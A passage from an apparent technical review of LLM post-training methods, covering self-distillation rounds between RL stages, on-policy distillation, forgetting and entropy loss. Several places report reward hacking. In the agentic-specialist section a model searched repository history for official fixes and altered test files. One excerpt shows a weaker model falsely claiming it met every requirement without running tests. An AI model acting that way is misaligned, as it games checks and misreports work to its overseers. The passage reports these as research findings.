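The language term starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 for every non-English word in the trace. Microsoft AI added it for stability, because mixed-language traces coincided with growing mismatches between the training and generating software, whereas DeepSeek had added its language reward to make traces easier to read. The length penalty is larger on questions the model usually gets right, which discourages padding on easy problems and allows long reasoning on hard ones. Microsoft AI raised the maximum response length in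 steps from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and dropped the length penalty at the last step.

Microsoft AI interrupted reinforcement learning for rounds of supervised fine-tuning, which it calls self-distillation. Each round fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on responses already generated during reinforcement learning, so no new ones had to be sampled. Microsoft AI used these rounds to move the model from a raw text prompt to a proper chat format, to recover from collapsed runs, and to transfer progress to a newer base model, which is impossible when continuing from old weights. The rounds also let it filter out responses that gamed the reward. It does not list making the reasoning more readable as a purpose. Rounds to recover from collapses became rarer as the software improved.

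Microsoft AI tested several ways of building the training set, but reports the results in words rather than scores:

| Choice | Finding |
|---|---|
| Number of traces | About 1 million matched the reinforced model. Many more added little and risked leaving less room for exploration |
| Correct traces only, or wrong ones too | Similar results |
| Age of the checkpoints | Very early traces hurt, and the damage took many reinforcement steps to repair |
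| More prompts, or more traces per prompt | More prompts |
| Random choice, shortest traces or heuristic filters | Random choice |

The result for wrong answers suggests that much of what the model learned was how to approach a problem, which a failed attempt can also demonstrate. Microsoft AI still kept only correct traces because it had more than enough of them. The success of random selection counts somewhat against the re-anchoring interpretation, as does the finding that preferring short traces, a simple way to favour a form of writing, made the model worse.

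Microsoft AI also fine-tuned with a fairly high dropout rate of 15%, randomly switching off part of the network at each step. This kept the model's output more varied and improved the reinforcement learning that followed.

#### Three specialists, one model

Microsoft AI used this recipe to train three specialists. The specialist for science, mathematics and contest programming had the longest training run and used more than 5 million problems. Microsoft AI rewrote most multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones because guessing made their rewards unreliable.

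The agentic specialist learned to use tools and to fix real software, in about 266,000 environments built from public code repositories. It found ways to cheat, such as searching a repository's history for the official fix. Microsoft AI then deleted later history, restricted internet access and restored any test files the model had changed. Adding science and mathematics problems made this run more stable and improved its software results, but the agentic tasks did not improve its science and mathematics results.

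The helpfulness and safety specialist learned from human preferences, language-model judges and rules. If a safety judge found that a response broke policy, it got the minimum reward, however well written it was. The preference model gave 88% of such responses at least 3 out of 5, so simply averaging the scores would not have worked.

Microsoft AI then fine-tuned a single model on traces from all three, for four passes through the data:

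| Source | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

Judges and rules scored the helpfulness and safety traces on style and structure as well as correctness. The other two sources, which supply 98% of the text, went through a correctness check and a light filter for degenerate traces, so this part of the round is close to pure distillation.

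A short final reinforcement stage improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. Reasoning slowly got worse during this stage unless Microsoft AI kept some science and coding problems in the training data. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software.

#### How its traces changed

An appendix compares excerpts from weaker and stronger checkpoints. One AIME problem asks for the sum of three values of k. The weaker model guesses from numbers in the question, settles on 40, 152 and 512, and answers 704. The stronger model derives four candidates, checks each, rejects 512 because it breaks a condition in the problem, and correctly answers 240. In another excerpt, the stronger model rechecks its general argument ("Wait, let's re-examine") by testing it on a grid with a single square.

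The stronger traces contain better reasons for their answers, and a reader with enough mathematics can follow them. Reinforcement learning on answers can therefore improve reasoning in ways people would endorse, without a supervised round designed to do so. But Microsoft AI chose the excerpts to illustrate its points, and the mathematics run included several supervised rounds, so we can't tell from the excerpts how much each kind of training contributed.

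A style filter could easily select the weaker model's trace in the software excerpts, because that trace is more polished but less sound. The weaker model writes a tidy, confident summary claiming to have met every requirement, but it has run no unit tests. The stronger model writes less smoothly, but it runs the tests and rechecks the requirements one by one.

### On-policy distillation

A known weakness of fine-tuning on saved traces is that the student practises continuing its teacher's text but in use has to continue its own. One mistake can put it in a context that no training example covered, which leads to further mistakes. *Open-MOPD* (2026), an open recipe for merging specialists, describes this mismatch as the main difference between fine-tuning on saved traces and *on-policy distillation*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text itself, and the teacher reads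 each response in a single pass and assigns a probability to every token.

The arithmetic resembles GRPO with a different advantage. In *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the advantage of token y_t is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token's score is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. Because each token has its own score, training doesn't require a group of responses to compare, and Z.ai samples one response per prompt.

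Suppose a student working on the baker's problem has written "6 × 12 =". The student gives 72 a probability of 60% and 62 a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives them 95% and 1%. The reward is +0.46 for writing 72 and −3.40 for writing 62. Unlike outcome reward, this reward penalizes the wrong step even when the final answer is right.

That correction depends entirely on the teacher. If the teacher often writes the same bad step, the student learns to keep it. On-policy distillation also has no step where developers filter finished traces. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialist models to teach one student and turned off answer checking for this stage, so the student learned only from the teachers' probabilities. This makes on-policy distillation closer to simple copying than a filtered round is.

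An older checkpoint could still serve as a teacher to keep the model from drifting too far. Z.ai found that successive reinforcement learning stages eroded skills learned earlier, so in a final step it used checkpoints from the ends of previous stages as teachers for the current model. If an earlier checkpoint wrote more clearly, this would also move the current model's style back toward it, although Z.ai's stated aim was to recover skills.

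#### Which direction the student is pulled

Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation usually penalize different mistakes. Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces minimizes the *forward* KL divergence, which is large when the student rarely generates something the teacher often generates, so it pushes the student to cover all of the teacher's kinds of output. On-policy distillation usually minimizes the *reverse* KL divergence, which is large when the student generates something the teacher would not, so it lets the student cover only a few of them.

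In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) independently varied the direction of the KL divergence (forward or reverse), the learning rate and the source of the training text. The KL direction affected accuracy and the range of outputs more than the source of the text did. Forward KL worked well regardless of the source, but reverse KL worked better when the student model generated the text.

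Developers also differ in how much information they take from the teacher. *Motif 3* uses only the probability of the token that the student wrote. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which covers a command-line model with four specialist teachers, does the same but caps the size of each score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because DeepSeek found single-token estimates noisy and often unstable. Storing that many numbers for every position would be impractical, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities as needed.

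### Comparing the two methods directly

Several papers reported that on-policy distillation clearly outperforms fine-tuning. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, argue that most of the difference came from poorly chosen fine-tuning settings. They trained specialists from four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, then merged the specialists with each method, choosing the learning rate separately for the two methods. One set of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered three tasks in which a model acts in a simulated environment.

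For the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on correct traces recovered 98.2% and 99.0% of the specialists' gains on the two sets. On-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%, but its training took 15 and 23 times as many processor hours. These ratios exclude the processor time used once to generate the teachers' traces, so they somewhat overstate how much time fine-tuning saves.

Changing only the learning rate moved the fine-tuned model's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Keeping only successful traces raised fine-tuning's recovery by 6.5 and 7.0 percentage points, but added at most 1.6 points for the on-policy methods. The benefit of filtering seems to conflict with Microsoft AI's finding that wrong traces did no harm. However, Microsoft AI worked on a far larger scale and resumed reinforcement learning afterwards, which could have repaired any harm from the wrong traces.

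Xie and colleagues also re-ran four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten fine-tuning by 5.5 to 34.3 points. When they tuned both methods and used filtered traces for fine-tuning, distillation's lead fell to between 0.1 and 2.8 points. In *Open-MOPD*, the comparison most similar to merging specialists, the lead fell from 5.5 points to 0.5.

The methods' results diverged when the teachers were larger than the student. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, with recovery measured against each teacher group's own gains.

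| Specialists | Method | Gain recovered, 1.7B teachers | Gain recovered, 8B teachers | Change on other tasks, 1.7B teachers | Change on other tasks, 8B teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Fine-tuning | 94.7% | 92.5% | −6.3 | −9.2 |
| Mixed | On-policy distillation | 96.9% | 77.4% | −6.1 | −2.3 |
| Environments | Fine-tuning | 98.3% | 99.3% | −5.4 | −14.8 |
| Environments | On-policy distillation | 96.8% | 73.3% | −2.1 | −3.3 |

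Fine-tuning transferred more of the larger teachers' skill to the student but did much more damage to its other abilities. On-policy distillation trains the student on text it writes itself, which seems to protect those abilities but limit how much it can learn. Fine-tuning is probably better for a developer who wants to change a model's reasoning substantially, provided the rest of the data protects its other skills.

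As a middle course, *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) reuses the responses that specialists wrote during reinforcement learning, but presents them in the order they were written. The student starts with text close to its own, then trains on responses from progressively later in the specialists' training. Microsoft AI found that very early traces were harmful, but it trained on traces from different periods together, so order may be what makes early traces useful.

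Specialists that share an ancestor can be combined without gradient training by averaging or adding their weight changes. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, this recovered 99% of the gains for the 8-billion-parameter model but 87% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates a merged model layer by layer, using a few hundred answers written by the teachers. The merged model matched its mathematics specialist only after the researchers removed a few answers that were stuck in loops and made up a large share of the tokens.

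### What recent models do

Most recent reports describe merging specialist models, often through on-policy distillation. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a scientific model that merges one policy for reasoning with another for agentic tasks. According to research notes on *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI trained nine specialists for that model, one for each combination of subject area and reasoning effort. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a method closer to the older recipe, in which the South Korean company Upstage added successful traces from preliminary reinforcement learning runs to the fine-tuning data for its 102-billion-parameter model.

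| Model | Source of the text | Starting point and next step | Filter or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open, January 2026 | Preliminary reinforcement runs, with much other data | Mid-trained model; then reinforcement and preference training | Success, difficulty, manual checks on hard questions |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | The student, taught by earlier checkpoints | Latest reinforced model; last stage | Teacher's probability for each token |
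| MAI-Thinking-1, June 2026 | Three specialists | Mid-trained model; then light reinforcement | Correctness; style for helpfulness data |
| DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | The student, taught by more than ten specialists | Follows specialist training; produces the final model | Teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | The student, taught by nine specialists | Follows fine-tuning and specialist training | Teachers' probabilities |
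| Motif 3, August 2026 | The student, taught by seven specialists | General fine-tuned model | Teacher's probability for each token |
| Intern-S2-Preview, August 2026 | The student, taught by two policies | Follows separate reinforcement; produces the released model | Teacher's probability for each token |
| IQuest-Q1, October 2026 | The student, taught by four specialists | Model from the second fine-tuning stage | Teacher's probability for each token, capped |

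Developers also use on-policy distillation to train small models from large ones. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) places this step between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reports that reinforcement learning consistently worked better after distillation than directly after fine-tuning.

None of these on-policy mergers uses a filter for readable reasoning between teacher and student, so if the specialists reason in ways people can't follow, the final model will tend to do so too. Any correction has to happen earlier, in the specialists' fine-tuning and rewards.

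Training separate specialists lets teams work in parallel and change one specialist without retuning the rest. This advantage is better supported than the usual argument, made in both *DeepSeek-V4* and *Intern-S2-Preview*, that training one model on everything creates conflicts. When Xie and colleagues trained a single model on all the tasks at once, it recovered between 92% and 104% of the specialists' gains. Preliminary tests for *Intern-S2-Preview* also suggested that training a specialist for every narrow field used a lot of resources and added little.

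### General data and forgetting

Fine-tuning changes weights that many skills share, but its objective measures only how well the model predicts the training text. Other skills can therefore decline without affecting the training loss. Mixing in general data counteracts this by making those skills part of the objective. In a continued model, general data preserve abilities that reinforcement left intact. A restarted model lacks whatever the reinforced model learned that isn't in the traces, so general data also have to teach some of that again.

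The data mixed in have to match the skill the model might lose. When Microsoft AI restarted from a mid-trained model using traces from runs with short length limits, the model could lose its ability to handle long documents. Mixing in mid-training data reduced this loss. Upstage included 170 billion tokens of high-quality pre-training text in a mid-training phase of about 1,150 billion tokens. Later, when it trained Solar Open on human preferences, it kept some of the earlier reasoning problems in the training data.

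On-policy distillation reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets and distilled each into a fresh copy of the same model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks. On harder contest problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original model and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it. Some of the teachers' decline reflects how the researchers sorted the benchmarks, which was partly by whether the teachers got worse on them. But students distilled from Qwen3-32B, an outside teacher that generally outperformed the original model, still scored 3 points below the original model.

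Evidence conflicts on whether merging specialist models causes less forgetting than training one model on everything. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the merged model lost 11.2 points on the harder problems and the jointly trained model lost 15.7. Xie and colleagues, using different tasks, found that the merged model lost 2.5 points and the jointly trained model lost 1.1.

On-policy training may appear to cause less forgetting partly because it takes smaller steps. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate governed forgetting. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, the best learning rates for fine-tuning were about five times those for the on-policy methods, and fine-tuning caused slightly more forgetting, by 1.1 points on average. A developer worried about forgetting could therefore try a lower learning rate before switching methods.

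Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tried replay, adding training that preserved the original model's behaviour. This improved results on five of eight benchmarks outside the training range and lowered results within it only slightly. On AIME 2025, the student scored higher than both the original model and its teacher. When they combined a stronger teacher with broader data, the forgetting disappeared.

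These experiments all measure skills, so they don't show whether general data also make reasoning more readable. Z.ai came closest to using data to anchor style. It found that training only on model-generated responses made GLM-5 verbose and formulaic, so it added responses by human experts to the general reinforcement stage. That stage covered tasks such as writing, translation and role-play, where the reply itself matters most. Human examples may not have the same effect on a long mathematical trace, because the reward there depends on the answer and few people write out their reasoning at such length.

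## Returning to reinforcement learning and deciding how many rounds to run

A supervised round can raise a model's score but make the next reinforcement learning stage less effective. To learn from rewards, a model has to give varied responses to the same prompt, get some right and others wrong, and have weights that still respond to training. Accuracy after fine-tuning does not reliably show whether a model meets these conditions.

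### Entropy and the lost signal

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next token it is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Suppose a model has written "6 × 12 =" and gives 72 a probability of 60%, 62 a probability of 30% and one other number 10%. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.90. If fine-tuning raises 72 to 99% and leaves 1% for 62, the entropy falls to 0.06. That is harmless here, because the sum has one right answer. But where a model chooses between two approaches to a problem, a similar drop means that it hardly ever tries one of them, and reinforcement learning can't reward an approach that never appears in the samples.

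When the reward depends only on correctness, GRPO also gets no signal from a group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, because every reward equals the group's average and every advantage is 0.

For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Accuracy on the prompt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
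|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

A supervised round that raises accuracy on a prompt from 90% to 99% cuts the share of useful groups of 8 from 57% to 8%, so the developer needs harder prompts sooner when the round works well.

In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each reinforcement learning stage, they removed the questions that the model answered correctly in all five sampled responses. They kept the questions that it answered incorrectly every time, in case a later model could solve them. When they left the correctly answered questions in, a 3-billion-parameter model's final score fell from 0.440 to 0.432, where the score is the average share of answers that exactly match the reference on seven benchmarks.

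He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Learn*, removed the all-wrong questions instead, because they found that the model rarely answered them correctly later in the stage. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 44.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.2% to 41.7% for a 1-billion-parameter model. When kept, these questions take up places in each batch but give GRPO no reward signal.

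### When fine-tuning goes on too long

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and saved checkpoints after 2 and 32 passes through the data. They then ran the same GRPO training from each checkpoint. The scores below give equal weight to mathematics benchmarks and to benchmarks in other subjects.

| | 2 passes | 32 passes | 32 passes, then repair |
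|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 0.184 | 0.024 | – |
| Score before reinforcement | 9.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| Score after reinforcement | 17.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 |

The checkpoint with more fine-tuning performed better at the start of reinforcement learning but worse by the end. Its gradients were larger during training, yet its weights changed less and its reward rose less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of *plasticity*. They link it to overconfident predictions and to a small set of parameters that the long fine-tuning had moved far from their original values.

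Their repair, Rejuvenation, first averages the over-trained weights with those of the base model, which halves every change that fine-tuning made. It then identifies the neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions and resets them to their base values. The repair roughly halved the model's score, so anyone choosing a checkpoint by its score at the handoff would have rejected it, but it finished highest after reinforcement learning.

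Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, and resetting the neurons added 0.5. Stopping after 2 passes also gave 17.0, so the repair is mainly useful to someone who has only an over-trained checkpoint. With Qwen3-8B trained to use tools, the repaired model finished at 53.9 and the moderately trained one at 53.8. Thirty-two passes is far more than the two or three DeepSeek used for R1 or the four Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1, so the experiment shows that over-training can do damage, but not how much damage an ordinary supervised round does.

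### A softer target for fine-tuning

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, tried to prevent the damage by changing what the model learns to match. Ordinary fine-tuning aims for a probability of 100% on the example's next token and 0% on everything else. GIFT starts from the base model's probabilities and raises the example's token:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(v) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)\; e^{\beta\,[v = y^*]}}{Z}$$

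Here y* is the example's token, the bracket is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities of the other tokens stay in the same proportion to one another. As β grows, the target approaches that of ordinary fine-tuning.

The formula has the same form as the best policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is the starting policy multiplied by an exponential of the reward. That penalty usually measures distance from the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning leaves the alternatives almost no probability, exploring them in the next stage incurs a very large penalty. The penalty matters less in runs such as DeepSeek's, where it was small and the reference model changed regularly. Even without a penalty, the model would rarely sample the alternatives.

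Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for six passes on 10,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions and ran GRPO on 10,000 other problems. The scores cover four mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning, and four mathematics and two programming benchmarks after it.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, GIFT | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before reinforcement | 46.6 | 46.1 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
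| pass@8 before reinforcement | 58.0 | 63.2 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| pass@1 after reinforcement | 55.1 | 59.6 | 34.1 | 39.1 |

On the same six benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning alone scored 55.2 and 34.0, so the reinforcement learning that followed it added almost nothing. Label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over all the other tokens, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both models. The benefit therefore seems to depend on keeping the base model's ranking of the alternative tokens.

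It is less clear how much GIFT would help with self-generated traces. With β at 10, the value used for Llama, a token the base model gave 10% probability gets a target of 99.96%, close to the 100% used in ordinary fine-tuning. A token the base model gave 0.01% gets a target of only 69%. GIFT therefore softens the target most for tokens the base model considered unlikely, and traces from a model trained from that base probably contain fewer of these than DeepSeek-R1's solutions do.

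### Choosing the checkpoint to hand over

Both experiments suggest looking at pass@k as well as pass@1 before resuming reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found further support for this when they applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved while pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

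They also found that the order of training affected the variety of solutions. On grade-school mathematics, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the pre-trained model raised both. Bansal and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so there were few new ones left to find. If they are right, an alternating pipeline should use new prompts when reinforcement learning resumes.

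Liang and colleagues used entropy to choose when to return to reinforcement learning. Their supervised step was a form of on-policy distillation in which the same model acted as a teacher that saw the search queries from one of its own successful attempts and a student that saw only the question. In the second round, this training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.429 to 0.438, while its entropy fell to 69% of the starting value. Reinforcement learning from the final distillation checkpoint then lowered the score to 0.432, while reinforcement learning from an earlier checkpoint that had kept 86% of its entropy reached 0.437.

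Their rule is to take the most accurate checkpoint that keeps at least 85% of its entropy. Without the rule, the final score after three rounds was 0.434 instead of 0.440. The threshold suited one small model and one task, so other developers would need to find their own. The rule also serves no purpose if training is about to end, because the last checkpoint, at 0.438, was already as good as the best result of the extra reinforcement stage.

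### Is another round worth running?

Another complete cycle is worthwhile if it produces a better model than continuing reinforcement learning would with the same compute. Both models need to be tested on problems that were not used for sampling, training or choosing checkpoints. A small difference between them could come from the random seed, so it needs to be checked with repeated runs. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, ran fine-tuning and reinforcement learning three times with different random seeds. Across these runs, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and some individual benchmarks varied by more than a point.

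The number of newly solved prompts shows whether the model could learn anything new from another round. *Iris* (2026), a report on two search agents, makes this check part of training. After each reinforcement learning stage, the developers look for questions that the model solved at least once but no more than half the time. For each question, they keep the successful attempt with the fewest searches above a set minimum. They fine-tune on these attempts and resume reinforcement learning. Fewer questions qualify as the model improves, and the developers use this decline to decide when to stop.

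The pool can also shrink for a bad reason. A model that has lost variety tends to get each question either always right or always wrong, and both kinds of question drop out. A developer should therefore check whether the pass rates of the missing questions rose above half or fell to zero. *Iris* gives no scores for individual cycles, so its strong final results don't show how well the stopping signal works.

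Counts of newly solved prompts also rise by chance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 prompts. With 16 samples per prompt, it solves about 149 of them. If the developer samples the same unchanged model again, it solves about 126 of the remaining 851. The fair test is to draw the same number of fresh samples from the old and new models and compare how many prompts each solves.

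Most of the compute for another cycle probably goes to the reinforcement stage, since DeepSeek used little compute to make R1's supervised data. But collecting the data takes more compute as the easier prompts run out. At 1% accuracy, for example, the model needs 100 samples on average to produce a correct trace.

None of these signals measures readability, so a developer who runs the rounds to improve it has to measure it separately. It is best measured after the next reinforcement learning stage, because that stage may undo the gains from the supervised round.

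### How quickly the gains shrink

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that the gains from ReST-EM, which repeats supervised rounds, shrank after a couple of rounds. More recently, Tencent used an alternating pipeline to train its robot-control model and stopped after one cycle.

Liang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.415 after the first reinforcement learning stage, 0.421 after the first self-distillation, 0.429 after the second reinforcement learning stage and 0.437 after the third. The last self-distillation added only 0.003, about the size of the random variation that Limozin and colleagues found on different tasks.

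They also tested whether alternating was necessary:

| Training | Final score |
|---|---|
| GRPO only | 0.426 |
| GRPO alternating with fine-tuning on the model's successful traces | 0.428 |
| GRPO alternating with self-distillation, reusing the first round's traces | 0.430 |
| All GRPO stages, then one self-distillation | 0.432 |
| GRPO alternating with self-distillation, using new traces each round | 0.440 |

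GRPO alone, run for as many steps as the full method, peaked at 0.427 and then declined, so extra training time does not explain the best result. Alternating and collecting new traces each time both helped. But the method in the second row, which is the closest to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, beat GRPO alone by only 0.002. For this task, imitating the model's own successes between reinforcement learning stages added almost no accuracy. Better fine-tuning settings might narrow the gap to self-distillation, as they did when Xie and colleagues re-ran other comparisons.

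More rounds can also lower accuracy. He and colleagues alternated fine-tuning and GRPO four times on their 0.5-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose from 39.4% to 45.3% after the first iteration and 49.7% after the second, then fell to 42.7% after the third and 39.8% after the fourth. They suggest that the later data added noise or made the model too specialized. They also reused the original fine-tuning data in every iteration, so the kind of over-training that Liu and colleagues studied could have contributed. This result comes from one very small model, but it is a good reason to save every checkpoint and keep testing on held-out problems.

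### Learning from prompts that the model always fails

A filter can't supply a correct trace for a prompt that the model never solves, so some methods bring in help from outside.

According to Limozin and colleagues, ReLIFT uses the model's success rate during reinforcement learning to identify problems the model can't solve, fine-tunes it on expert solutions to those problems, and then resumes reinforcement learning. It repeats this cycle as training goes on, and the set of unsolved problems shrinks. ReLIFT thus uses supervised training for the hardest questions and reinforcement learning for those the model can already partly solve.

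He and colleagues wait until the next supervised stage and make use of the failed attempts. For each prompt on which every response was wrong, they pick one that contains a substantial attempt and a clear final answer. A larger model, qwen-plus, then finds the first mistake. In one example, the small model had to work out how many Easter eggs six people collected, but it used a single variable for eggs that another person, Emma, had gathered in two separate rounds. It answered 400 instead of 220. The larger model's diagnosis becomes three training examples, which teach the small model to

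- identify the mistake and explain it,
- write the correct next step from the point where the attempt went wrong,
- solve the whole problem in a few short steps.

Adding these examples raised average accuracy by 1.1 points on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 1.4 points on the 1-billion-parameter model. Removing the failed prompts from reinforcement learning had helped more than learning from them did, raising accuracy by about 2 points on each model.

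### Mixing the two kinds of training more finely

ReLIFT is one of several methods that replace long separate stages with more frequent switching or a combined objective. Their developers reported that these methods beat fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues found that two software faults had weakened the baselines in many of those comparisons.

The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, developers often split a batch into smaller parts, add up the gradients and update the weights once. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics processor, it copied over only the first part's gradients, so the rest of the batch had no effect on the weights. The fault entered the library in September 2024, and the maintainers have since accepted a fix.

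The smaller fault was that some training frameworks averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those means. All response tokens should count equally, but if one batch has 100 and another has 900, each token in the smaller batch counts nine times as much as one in the larger batch.

With both faults present, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave an average score of 48.3. Fixing the averaging raised it to 49.1, fixing the optimizer raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. A separate framework without the faults gave 53.8. The finer-mixing methods didn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer fault lowered only the scores of their baselines. The baseline for one method, SRFT, was weak instead because its learning rate was a tenth of what the others used.

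All the methods below used about 46,000 prompts with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 as training data. The Qwen scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the Llama scores are averages over five.

| Method | How it combines the two | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | Two whole stages | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| ReLIFT | Switches to fine-tuning for unsolved problems | 48.8 | 15.6 |
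| LUFFY | Adds expert solutions to GRPO's groups | 46.3 | 14.4 |
| Prefix-RFT | Has the model continue the opening of an expert solution | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | Imitates when every response fails, otherwise uses GRPO | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | Uses both objectives in every batch | 53.2 | 16.2 |

The two-stage pipeline scored highest on both models. A version with 50 reinforcement steps instead of 500 scored 55.6 on Qwen, using less than half of ReLIFT's estimated compute. The pipeline's lead was larger on Llama, which was pre-trained on less mathematics. Because Llama was fine-tuned first, it received about 60% of the possible reward as soon as reinforcement learning began. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, its reward started near zero and never passed 30%, so most of their early groups probably provided no training signal.

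Limozin and colleagues re-ran only ReLIFT and LUFFY, once each, and took the other methods' scores from published papers. Their LUFFY run scored below the published 50.1, but the two-stage pipeline beats the published score as well. SRFT did better than the two-stage pipeline on science and general knowledge, scoring 62.5 against 59.9. None of the experiments compared here tested finer mixing after a proper fine-tuning stage, when the model would already solve many of the problems.

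These results also show that reinforcement learning can still help after ordinary fine-tuning. It added 4.8 points on Qwen here, but nothing in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who used a different Qwen model, less data and a different training schedule.

At every step, Bansal and colleagues calculated one weight update from reinforcement learning and another from fine-tuning, each with its own optimizer, and applied the average. Among the methods that used a single example solution per question, this gave the highest pass@32 at every pre-training checkpoint they tested. It also avoided the loss of 5 to 8 points on general benchmarks that followed separate fine-tuning. However, its pass@1 was lower than that of either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning alone, so it may suit an intermediate stage better than a final one.

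ReLIFT, the other methods in the table and Bansal and colleagues' averaging all learn from outside demonstrations. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions can teach a small model things it could not have found itself, which is a large part of why a full supervised stage helped Llama so much. A round of training on the model's own filtered traces has no such source of new knowledge. The comparison by Limozin and colleagues is therefore good evidence for a thorough cold start when better solutions are available, but it doesn't test whether a developer should interrupt reinforcement learning later to train on the model's own traces. The controls in *Search-E1* do test this, and only self-distillation showed a clear benefit.

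## Testing whether a round changed the reasoning or copied it

The controls in *Search-E1* compared accuracy, so they show whether a supervised round was worth running but not what it did to the reasoning. DeepSeek's stage scores have the same limitation, and the starting weights, filter and data all changed between Dev2 and Dev3. To tell re-anchoring from distillation, researchers would have to vary these separately and study the traces as well as the answers.

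### The crossed experiment

The experiment uses a reinforced model and the earlier checkpoint it came from. Researchers sample traces from the reinforced model and build two training sets, one of correct traces and one of traces that are both correct and readable. They fine-tune each checkpoint on each set, producing four models. For a fifth model, they replace the supervised round with more reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute.

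Filtering for readability rejects more traces, probably most often on hard questions, so the readable set could end up smaller and easier than the other. One way to keep the sets equal is to use only questions with at least one readable correct trace, and to take the same number of traces and about the same amount of text from each. The readable set still needs more sampling, and the comparison should include that compute. Any general data should be the same for all four models. The next reinforcement stage should reward only correct answers, because a language reward would keep every model's language consistent regardless of what the round had done.

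Researchers would test the models on new questions before the round, after it, and after the next reinforcement stage. Suppose readers see each model's trace beside the original reinforced model's trace for the same question, without knowing which is which, and choose the one that is easier to follow. A score of 50% means no difference. These results are invented:

| Training set and starting point | After the round | After the next reinforcement stage |
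|---|---|---|
| Correct, continued | 50% | 48% |
| Correct, restarted | 54% | 50% |
| Correct and readable, continued | 66% | 51% |
| Correct and readable, restarted | 70% | 53% |

The effect of the readability filter is the average of the last two rows minus the average of the first two, which is 16 points after the round. The effect of restarting, calculated the same way, is 4 points. After the next reinforcement stage, the two effects are 3 points and 2 points. In this invented case, the filter caused most of the change during the round, and reinforcement learning then removed most of the filter's effect.

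| What to look at | Result that favours re-anchoring | Result that favours distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted model, correct traces only | Easier to follow than the reinforced model | Reads like the reinforced model |
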